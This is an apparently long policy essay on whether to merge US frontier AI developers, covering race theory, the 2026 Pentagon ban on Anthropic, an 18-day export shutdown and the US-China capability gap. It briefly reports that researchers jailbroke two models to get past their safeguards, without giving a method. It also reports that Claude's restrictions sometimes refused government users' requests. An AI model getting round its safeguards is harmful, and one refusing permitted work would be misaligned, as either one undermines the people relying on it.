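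The threat of a Chinese attack depends on what the AI can do, so a private company close to superintelligence would face it too. A national project would still be worse because it would make American intentions clearer, and if it put its chips in one place, China could stop American progress with one successful attack. Five developers with many data centers would be much harder to disable.

Deterrence of this kind also conflicts with good security, because it works only while each country can still damage the other's project. An SL5 facility would take years to build, and China could watch the construction. If Chinese leaders believed they would soon lose the ability to interfere, they would have a reason to act before the facility was finished.

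The most extreme response would be war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that leaders who believe AGI would let a rival dominate them have an incentive to fight before the rival gets it. The danger is greater if the rival can't convincingly promise not to use AGI that way. A government would find that promise especially hard to make if its military commanded the project. Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which he thinks could be less adversarial than a purely national project. It might reassure the allies more than it reassured China, since he would also deny advanced chips to countries that didn't accept international safeguards.

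### Would a larger lead make the race safer?

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to get far enough ahead to use part of its lead for safety work. Hadshar and Davidson agree that a larger lead would make this possible, though they have doubts about whether a national project would use it that way.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a formal model of an AI race between *n* teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a random ability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

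A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's ability, not even their own. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, every team chooses:

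*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With more teams, each takes fewer precautions because it is less likely to win and has less to lose by taking a risk. But the number of teams (*n*) and enmity (*e*) have equal weight, so cutting the number of teams from six to two makes no difference if enmity triples.

If each team knows its own ability, *c*, but not the others', it chooses *s* = *c* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*e*). The table applies both formulas to an invented example with *μ* = 1. Six teams could represent the five American developers and one Chinese rival, and two could represent a national project in each country.

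| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's ability | Chance of disaster if each team knows its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.3 | 44% | 66% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0% | 49% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 44% | 65% |

A merger makes the race much safer if enmity stays at 0.3, but has almost no effect if enmity rises to 0.9. Enmity could plausibly rise, because American officials would presumably mind losing to China more than OpenAI's staff would mind losing to Anthropic. The table also shows that, surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to catch up.

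When all the teams know each other's abilities, the leader chooses a level of caution *s* = *Δ* / *e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking it. The number of teams now matters only insofar as it changes the size of the lead. This supports the case for speeding up first and slowing down later, but it also shows why theft matters for safety. If China stole the leader's model, *Δ* would fall to almost nothing, and the leader would have little reason to be careful.

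The model leaves out a lot. All the teams in the model have the same enmity and range of abilities, although a merged American project would probably start well ahead of its Chinese rival. They choose their precautions once, precautions only slow them down, and one team wins everything. The teams also can't negotiate, inspect each other's work or sabotage it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think negotiation is the most important of these possibilities. They describe how supporters of racing see the choice:

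- If both countries hold back, each gets a payoff of 3.
- If both race, each gets 2.
- If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

With these payoffs, a country should race whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the payoffs make racing look too attractive, because a disaster would hurt the winner too. They also point out that each country can influence the other's choice. In 2025, they didn't think the United States and China were racing to AGI yet. If they were right, an American national project could start that race.

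### What Chinese commentators made of American plans

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views. Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against distillation. Chinese commentators paid a lot of attention to these two proposals.

Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, collected reactions to the proposed slowdown for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert, saw it as a way to pressure China and predicted, "No company will actually slow down." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called it a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming lead. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global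 governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development.

A state newspaper chooses which experts to quote, so these remarks are a better guide to the official line than to private opinion in Beijing. They were also about a slowdown, not a single national project. Still, they are a problem for any plan to use a larger lead to gain time for safety. If the United States built a national project, pulled ahead and then announced a pause, many people in China would probably assume that the pause was fake or meant to hold China back.

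A formal merger might surprise Beijing less than critics of a merger expect. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already see the American laboratories as part of the national-security system, partly because Anthropic has engineers working inside the National Security Agency. If Beijing shares this view, keeping the five companies private and separate won't reassure it much. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested an international body for AI, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that might include China. Its inspectors could give Beijing some way to check an American promise to slow down, whether from one project or five companies.

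## What happens when the government loses or bars a developer

In 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic from military work, although Chinese analysts may see the American laboratories as part of the national-security system. A few months later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models, and customers lost access to them for 18 days. The country still had as many frontier developers as before, so these events mainly tested the country's resilience.

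### The contract terms

Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Palantir had built it into the Maven Smart System, which helps the military analyze intelligence and choose targets. Anthropic also had a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

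On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on making the military "AI-first". *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) quotes its requirement that system designs "must enable component replacement at commercial velocity". This means the military should be able to change models about as fast as companies do. In the memorandum, Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to put the phrase "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

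Anthropic wouldn't accept that phrase without exceptions barring the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. The company said that neither limit affected current operations. Singh notes that both limits existed before the memorandum, so the Pentagon, not Anthropic, wanted to change the terms.

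The Pentagon held that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that a company may turn down the government's business but can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Claude's built-in restrictions had also stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked.

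Thayer's argument is strongest when a model refuses a task without warning, because commanders can plan around a limit only if they know about it. It is weaker against two written exceptions that the Pentagon could have read before it installed Claude.

### From threat to ban

During the talks, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its terms. jhallard points out that it is still unclear how the act could have applied. The government has mostly used the act to get more of a physical product or to get it sooner, but Anthropic was already supplying Claude, and the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on it.

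Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, February 27. When the company didn't give in, he announced that no military contractor could do business with it, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label lets the government exclude companies whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage, and Singh describes it as a tool for keeping out foreign firms such as Huawei.

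But the Pentagon still needed Claude. It required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it, a contradiction Anthropic stressed in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* confirmed that American forces used Claude in their attack on Iran just after the ban. Singh cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had ordered a halt to this use, the administration would have used its legal powers to keep access until it had a replacement.

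### What replaced Claude

OpenAI announced its own agreement for the classified networks within hours of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was rushed, and after a public backlash he added limits on surveillance like the ones Anthropic had wanted. The Pentagon quickly found a substitute, but OpenAI also placed conditions on use.

Installing the substitute took much longer. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models was simple. The hard part was replacing everything built around Claude. The military had to disconnect Claude from one system at a time, and any replacement had to pass security reviews. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that Maven used prompts and workflows built with Claude, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than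 a month just to begin moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Users also had to change their habits. People who have worked with a model for months know which answers to double-check. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at CSET, worried that users would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

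Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in an interview that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude by September 10 (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found SpaceXAI's Grok far faster than both. Michael had led the failed talks with Anthropic and publicly called its chief executive a liar, so he had reason to praise the replacements.

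The Pentagon had planned to remove Claude completely by the end of August. It did not finish until around the start of October, according to a BBC report summarized in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). That was about seven months after the ban. If the military had spent that time without a good model, it could have lost the benefit of the whole American lead over China.

The Pentagon hasn't published what the change cost. Palantir's Maven contracts could be worth $1 billion or more, but that covers the whole platform, and rebuilding parts of it presumably cost much less.

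### Where the courts and the parties stand

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, which is why the company has both won and lost in court. Anthropic (2026) explained how the two laws differ in its appeal brief.

| | California case | Washington case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military code | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Latest ruling | On August 27, Judge Rita Lin struck the measures down | On September 25, a panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, 2–1 |
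| Effect | The Pentagon may stop buying Claude, but may not order a wider boycott | The military can't use Claude, and neither can contractors in their military work |
| Next step | Reporters expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on October 13 |

Lin found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Under her ruling, the Pentagon can still choose another supplier (Popular AI 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but it can't cut a company off from its other customers as punishment for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

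In Washington, the appeals court majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The majority cited the model's refusals and a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing military operation overseas, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had worried at the hearing in May that the model was unpredictable. Unpredictability is a fair reason not to depend on Claude, but it is also a good reason not to let Claude run a weapon without human control, one of the two uses Anthropic had ruled out. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the same hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

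In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. The judges understandably left military needs to the Pentagon, so their decision offers little evidence on whether the ban weakened the military.

Anthropic warns that the September ruling leaves any company that refuses a Pentagon demand open to punishment, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop in October that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supports a rehearing and says the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to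 grant a rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The two sides are still on speaking terms. Anthropic signed the White House Accord only four days after it lost in Washington.

### Two models offline for 18 days

The June shutdown began when Amazon's researchers reportedly found a way to jailbreak Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, meaning to get around the safeguards that stop the models from helping with dangerous tasks. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about it. On June 12, about a day later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it needed a license to provide either model to any foreign person.

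Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. It took effect immediately. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted the odd result that one department considered Anthropic too dangerous for the government to use while another considered its models too dangerous for foreigners.

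The legal basis was doubtful. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its rules on "deemed exports", which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a foreigner who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the model, which stays on an American server. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the law on this point as unsettled. Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued on June 23.

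A week later, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license, according to Cybersecurity News (2026), and customers got the models back on July 1.

It isn't clear where those customers went in the meantime. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so these were the easiest substitutes. Competitors' models were also close in capability. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thought that by mid-July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was good enough that Anthropic had to drop a plan to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions, and that the Chinese model Kimi 3 might have added to the pressure.

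Some of the substitutes for a blocked American model are Chinese. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, writes that a Chinese developer released a model in June that may match Mythos in cybersecurity. He warns that blocking legitimate foreign customers sends their business to competitors. The 18-day interruption of Fable 5 probably didn't make many of them switch permanently, but a foreign company that lost access without notice has good reason to keep a non-American model ready.

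### Rasser's review agency

Martijn Rasser thinks the shutdown happened because the government has no standard way to check a security claim about a frontier model and only blunt tools for acting on one. He wants Congress to create a permanent agency to review such claims, with legal powers designed for AI emergencies, enough money and staff, and protection from industry influence. The agency would treat every developer the same way, and allied countries could eventually recognize its findings.

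A possible objection is that companies or politicians would capture the agency. Rasser answers that the June decision already looked like capture, because the government acted on Amazon's claims about Anthropic, and it is unclear whether anyone independent had checked them. Amazon has conflicting interests, since it is Anthropic's supplier and part-owner but also a competitor. The finding may have been correct, and Cybersecurity News reports that National Security Agency reviewers shared the concern, but a developer needs a way to answer such a claim before it loses its customers.

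The agency would probably help most by allowing smaller interventions. The reported jailbreak concerned certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. An agency with the right powers might have ordered Anthropic to block those tasks for a few weeks and left everything else running.

An agency would have helped much less in the Pentagon dispute, where the two sides disagreed about who should set the terms of use. Having one agency review all five developers by the same method would also create a new risk, because a mistake in that method could take several good models offline at once or let the same flaw through at all five.

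### Easy replacement or close integration

In his memorandum, Hegseth called for models that the military could replace quickly, but much of Claude's value to the military had come from being built into Maven. The more closely a model fits the data, software and habits of its users, the more useful it is and the longer it takes to remove.

In an invented example, a closely integrated model contributes 10% more than an easily replaceable one, but losing its supplier would leave users without a model for six months longer. Over a year, the extra equals 1.2 months of the model's normal contribution, so close integration is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the supplier is below 20% a year (1.2 ÷ 6). If integration adds 30%, the limit rises to 60%.

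The example gives every month equal weight, but losing a model harms an army far more in wartime than in peacetime, which lowers the acceptable risk. Keeping a second model installed and tested shortens the gap, but the military then has to pay for two models and train people on both.

A developer should be easier to replace on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, because it offers several models. It started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). But one official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, and complained of being unable to build agents or use a model inside an inbox. Other users may have had better tools, since the portal's task force was already training sailors to build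 AI agents in July. Still, if the official's experience is common, the military could gain more from connecting the models it has to software such as email than from adding another model.

The memorandum's demand that suppliers be easy to replace also conflicts with its demand for "any lawful use", because the first requires several willing suppliers and the second excludes those that insist on exceptions. The Pentagon has managed both so far, with eight companies under agreement since May. But hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter during the backlash over OpenAI's deal, and Google once left Project Maven. If a future order upset the staff of several companies, the Pentagon could lose the substitutes for the same reason it lost the original supplier.

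Maven also depends on Palantir, which runs the platform whichever model it uses, so a second model would not help if the platform itself went down.

### A six-week delay at one developer

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had also chosen to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and make models behave as intended, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued.

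Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, modeled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). Their median estimate was that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

Two quite different situations could produce such a small median. Other developers might reach the same capabilities at about the same time, in which case the United States has good substitutes for Anthropic. Or pretraining might not be what limits progress at the moment, in which case Anthropic could lose six weeks of it and catch up through other research, and might still be very hard to replace. The median alone therefore doesn't show that the country hardly needs Anthropic.

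The delay was also much less severe than losing a developer, because Anthropic kept its researchers, its chips and the models it already sold. If it had gone bankrupt, its customers would have needed new suppliers at once, and other developers would have needed time to hire its staff and take over its compute. The estimate also can't be multiplied to cover a longer halt, because a six-month halt might do far more than four times as much harm as a six-week one if researchers began to leave.

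The forecast concerns when capabilities arrive, not who can use them. In February, a Pentagon official admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rivals were "just behind" in specialized government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). That small gap led to a seven-month project for the military.

### Protection or waste?

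On one reading, having several developers protected the country in 2026. OpenAI agreed to replace Anthropic within hours, and seven months later the military was working without Claude. Michael drew the same lesson, telling Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever happened with Anthropic, because the leader can change every month.

The evidence for this reading is good, but it covers only a gradual exit. Claude kept running while the Pentagon installed its replacements, even during a war. In the first weeks, the military was protected by continued service from the company it had just banned, backed by a threat to compel that service. A sudden loss, such as from a cyberattack or bankruptcy, would have been much harder to handle.

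The other reading is that the government wasted part of a small national stock of capability. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used about a fifth of the five frontier developers' combined compute. But because the Pentagon can't combine Claude and ChatGPT into one model that is twice as good, it loses only the difference between Claude and the next-best model at each task, and only while Claude is ahead. If the five developers took equal turns in the lead, barring one would leave the military without the best model a fifth of the time. That might matter a great deal for finding security flaws before China does, though little for summarizing reports.

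The rest of the country kept most of the benefit of Claude. By April, court rulings had left other federal agencies free to use it, as MeriTalk reported, and defense contractors could use it outside their Pentagon work. Anthropic told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts, but investors still valued the company very highly when it listed its shares in November.

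The first reading has better support, because the military did replace Claude, while nobody has measured what it lost by doing so. But the two readings are compatible. Having several suppliers can help the military withstand a bad exclusion, but that doesn't justify the exclusion, which could still do harm later if other companies decide that military work is too risky.

A single national project would have avoided the argument over contract terms, because the government would have set them. But it would have been more vulnerable to a problem like the one in June, when a jailbreak took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Both models came from one company, and customers could turn to its older models or its competitors. If the country's only frontier developer had the same flaw in its newest models, officials would have to choose between leaving them running and reverting to older ones everywhere.

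## Does the best model or the widest use decide the contest?

Much of the disagreement about concentration is over whether the contest with China will be decided by the best model or by the widest use of good ones. Losing the newest American models for 18 days is very serious in the first case but closer to a nuisance in the second. If the first country to reach some decisive capability wins, the half-year gain from a merger could justify a lot of disruption. If use across the economy and the armed forces decides, half a year at the frontier matters less than low prices and a choice of suppliers, which competition tends to provide.

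The two views don't fit the policies perfectly. AT&T was a monopoly and still put telephones in most American homes, and five rival developers might reach a decisive capability sooner than one. But someone who expects a decisive capability will give up far more for a longer lead than someone who doesn't.

### The case for a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring military dominance, but the best model could matter more than the widest use even without that, because some abilities are valuable when very few people use them. An intelligence agency that learned to break a common form of encryption could read years of stored messages, regardless of how many factories in either country used AI.

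Models that are close in general ability can also differ widely in a particular ability that matters. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible part of websites. A week later, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests in which they gave Kimi K3 and other models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside Google's Chrome browser. According to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the best American models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that could hijack the target, while Kimi K3 turned none.

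A lead may become more valuable as AI takes over more AI research. Suppose effective compute grows 24-fold a year, as in the earlier example about pooling. A developer seven months ahead then has about six times as much effective compute as its rival. If automated research doubled the pace, so that a year's growth took six months, the same lead would give the developer about 41 times as much as its rival.

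But the follower can automate its research too, and seven months is a short time to turn a lead into power. The Pentagon needed about that long just to replace Claude. In a simulated attack on a company network with no defenders, China's Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The Chinese model was less reliable, but it could complete the same attack. A seven-month lead is decisive only if a government quickly uses it to do something its rival can't undo a few months later. Launching a cyberattack or breaking a code might qualify, but most uses of AI wouldn't.

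### The case for several contests

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay for Foreign Affairs, former senior Pentagon official Colin Kahl describes several competitions rather than a single race. They are over advanced models, compute, the technology and standards that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in machines such as robots and weapons. A lead in one doesn't automatically carry over to the others. Kahl expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with American companies selling the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology around the world and build it into machines. In January 2026 he already thought the best Chinese models were almost as good as American ones for everyday work such as summarizing documents and writing routine code.

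Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made a similar argument to a House committee in April. Chan (2026) accepted that the United States would have the decisive advantage if the contest depended only on compute and the race to AGI. Four American hyperscalers planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, planned to spend $53 billion over three years. But he thinks Chinese officials mainly want cheap and efficient models, wide adoption, and AI in the physical world, where China can use its factories and electronics supply chains. One Chinese company, Unitree, said it had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

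Chan's evidence on adoption is mostly about open-weight models. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Downloads are free, so they are a poor measure of economic benefit, and Chan notes that American companies earn much more from their models. He still concludes that the long-run winner will be the country that best turns AI into broad economic and social gains.

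*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, takes the widest view. It divides the industry into eight layers (raw materials, energy, semiconductors, cloud computing, models, communications networks, connected devices, and applications) and converts market shares in each into a score from 0 to 4. The analysts think American policymakers concentrate on chips, cloud computing and models because the United States is strong there. China controls much of the supply of critical raw materials, magnets and batteries, so it could hold up production of American robots and self-driving cars however good American models were.

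A merger of frontier developers would do very little for most of these layers. Rhodium Group wants the United States to pool its demand and production with its allies instead, because no Western country has a market large enough to match China's scale alone. It considers China the only country with a credible path to supplying nearly every layer by itself. China's weakness is that it needs foreign customers for what its factories produce, and allied countries could agree to keep Chinese equipment out of their networks.

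Rhodium's scores use current market shares, so they can't show how a much better model would change demand. China's plans are also easier to announce than to carry out. Beijing wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70% of the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but Rhodium finds its targets vague and hard to quantify. Kahl, Chan and Rhodium make a strong case if AI keeps improving at roughly its present pace. Their case is less persuasive to someone who expects a sudden break from that pace, because a country could lead in seven layers and still lose if the eighth made the others much less important.

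### What Beijing directs and what it leaves to rivalry

China's AI developers remain separate companies. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Z.ai all develop large models, and the best Chinese model has come from different companies at different times. In late 2025, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the country's own frontier. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index counted 30 Chinese models and 50 American ones, according to Caixin Global (2026).

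The state directs chipmaking much more firmly than model development, where it mostly lets developers compete. Chan calls the chip effort "Manhattan Project-like", with Huawei coordinating a network of chip factories and equipment makers. Beijing also sets adoption targets and has a $138 billion venture capital fund whose priorities include robotics. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* calls the government "hardware-pilled" and doubts it would spend the billions needed to keep open models going.

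China therefore has something like a national project for chips and open rivalry in models, and its models are closer to the American frontier than its chips are. But American-led export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, while Chinese developers can read American research and query American models, so the comparison isn't a fair test of whether rivalry works better than a national project.

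The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which proposed the American AGI program in 2024, has since published a study of the Chinese approach, *Two Loops* (2026). The study describes China as organized around open development and rapid deployment instead of a single breakthrough model. It leaves open whether Beijing prefers this approach or adopted it because chips were scarce.

Scarcity certainly shaped the research. Chan describes several ways in which Chinese developers save compute:

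- Their models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text.
- DeepSeek found a cheaper form of attention, the process by which a model relates different parts of a text to each other.
- Alibaba and Moonshot store model weights with fewer digits, which makes the models cheaper to run.

Z.ai and other competitors then adopted DeepSeek's method because DeepSeek had published it. Publication gives Chinese developers some of the benefit of pooled research without a merger. American frontier developers publish much less. Chan acknowledges that smuggled chips, data centers rented abroad and distillation have also helped Chinese developers.

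### How far behind is China?

The most careful public measurement of the gap comes from CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated both from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then plotted the best American and Chinese models by release date and found that the Chinese models reached the same ability about eight months after the American ones.

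On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. If GPT-5.5 had an even chance of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 would be expected to solve it about 7% of the time. The gap varied widely between tests. The two models tied at 96% on one mathematics competition, but on a private test of translating software between programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%.

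DeepSeek's own results made V4 look about as good as American models that were two months old. Fortune (2026) reports that the company estimated its lag at three to six months. CAISI is part of the American government, which has an interest in the result, but CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the scores and included some that developers couldn't have trained on. Its estimate also agrees with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI uses a different index and finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

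Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis intelligence index, which combines several tests. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. By December 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models on the index by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

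| Date in 2026 | Chinese model | Gap to the best American models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months across five fields |
| July | Kimi K3 | 0 successful hijacks out of 41, against an average of 20 |
| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 points on the Artificial Analysis index |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 11 to 12 points on the same index |

Assuming the index didn't change, the gap roughly quadrupled in six weeks because American developers released new models in November, while Kimi stayed the same. The gap shrinks with each Chinese release and grows with each American one, so a score taken on either date is misleading, and a lag measured in months is steadier. EconoTimes cites a separate index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American model. That is the newest estimate of the lag, but matching one American model isn't the same as matching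 the best one, and CAISI's tests deserve more trust.

### Does dispersal work, or does imitation?

China's experience supports keeping several American developers if China came this close because many companies tried different ideas. But it is little help in deciding how a leading country should organize its research if China came this close by copying, because the leader has nobody to copy.

There are signs that Chinese labs copy American models. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and the poor cybersecurity results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 are consistent with that accusation, according to The Decoder. The results may be poor because American models refuse many requests to attack software, so a lab copying them would get few useful answers on that subject.

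Chinese commentators argued about the same thing in the autumn. After American developers and agencies acted against distillation, Chinese developers went more than two months without a major release, putting out only smaller, cheaper models. Some people took this as proof that distillation had been essential. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, treats the arrival of Kimi K3.1 Pro as the most direct counterexample. It also repeats Moonshot's claim that K3 improved because of new designs, including a new training method and a new form of attention.

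The counterexample is weaker than it looks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the new model as Kimi K3 with further training, a stage at which copied answers are especially useful. The American measures may also have failed to stop the copying, since in November Reuters still found Chinese developers using American models' output.

But imitation can't be the whole explanation. Developers in many other countries could also collect answers from American models, and few have come as close to matching them. Chan adds that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and that American researchers recognize real innovations in Chinese papers. By 2022, as many as half of the researchers represented at one leading AI conference were Chinese.

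Competition probably helped China make good use of what it copied, because several companies tried to improve on the same American models and then published what worked. China has no merged developer to compare them with, so nobody knows whether one company with all their chips would have done better. The clearer lesson for the United States is that a lead can be short. Rivals with much less compute matched most American abilities within months, which lowers the value of any lead a merger could produce, unless the merged project also kept its models and methods secret.

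### Giving models away

Publishing a model's weights disperses AI further than any other policy, because the developer can't take the model back. The developer also gives up much of the revenue from selling access. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites an estimate that training a frontier open-weight model costs around $200 million. Releasing one is easiest to justify for a company or country that cares more about wide use than about income from the model itself.

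In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose a trade to get American developers to release more open-weight models. The developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust suits so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Under the proposal, a developer that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had checked their risks.

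Gupta, Fuller and Speer think the schedule matters because American open releases are now occasional and voluntary, so other companies can't plan around them. They explain that open models are cheap because any company with servers can offer the same model, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. Their plan would make the industry more concentrated by having rivals cooperate on security, and more dispersed by scheduling open releases. It would suit someone who believes that both the best model and wide use matter.

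One objection is that Chinese developers and the Chinese military could also download the American models, then study and retrain them without thousands of fake accounts. How much this would help them depends on the age of the model. If China trails by eight months, its developers would learn little from a year-old American model. But that model would also be weaker than the best Chinese open-weight models, so many foreign companies would have no reason to switch. A three-month-old model would attract more users but also help China more.

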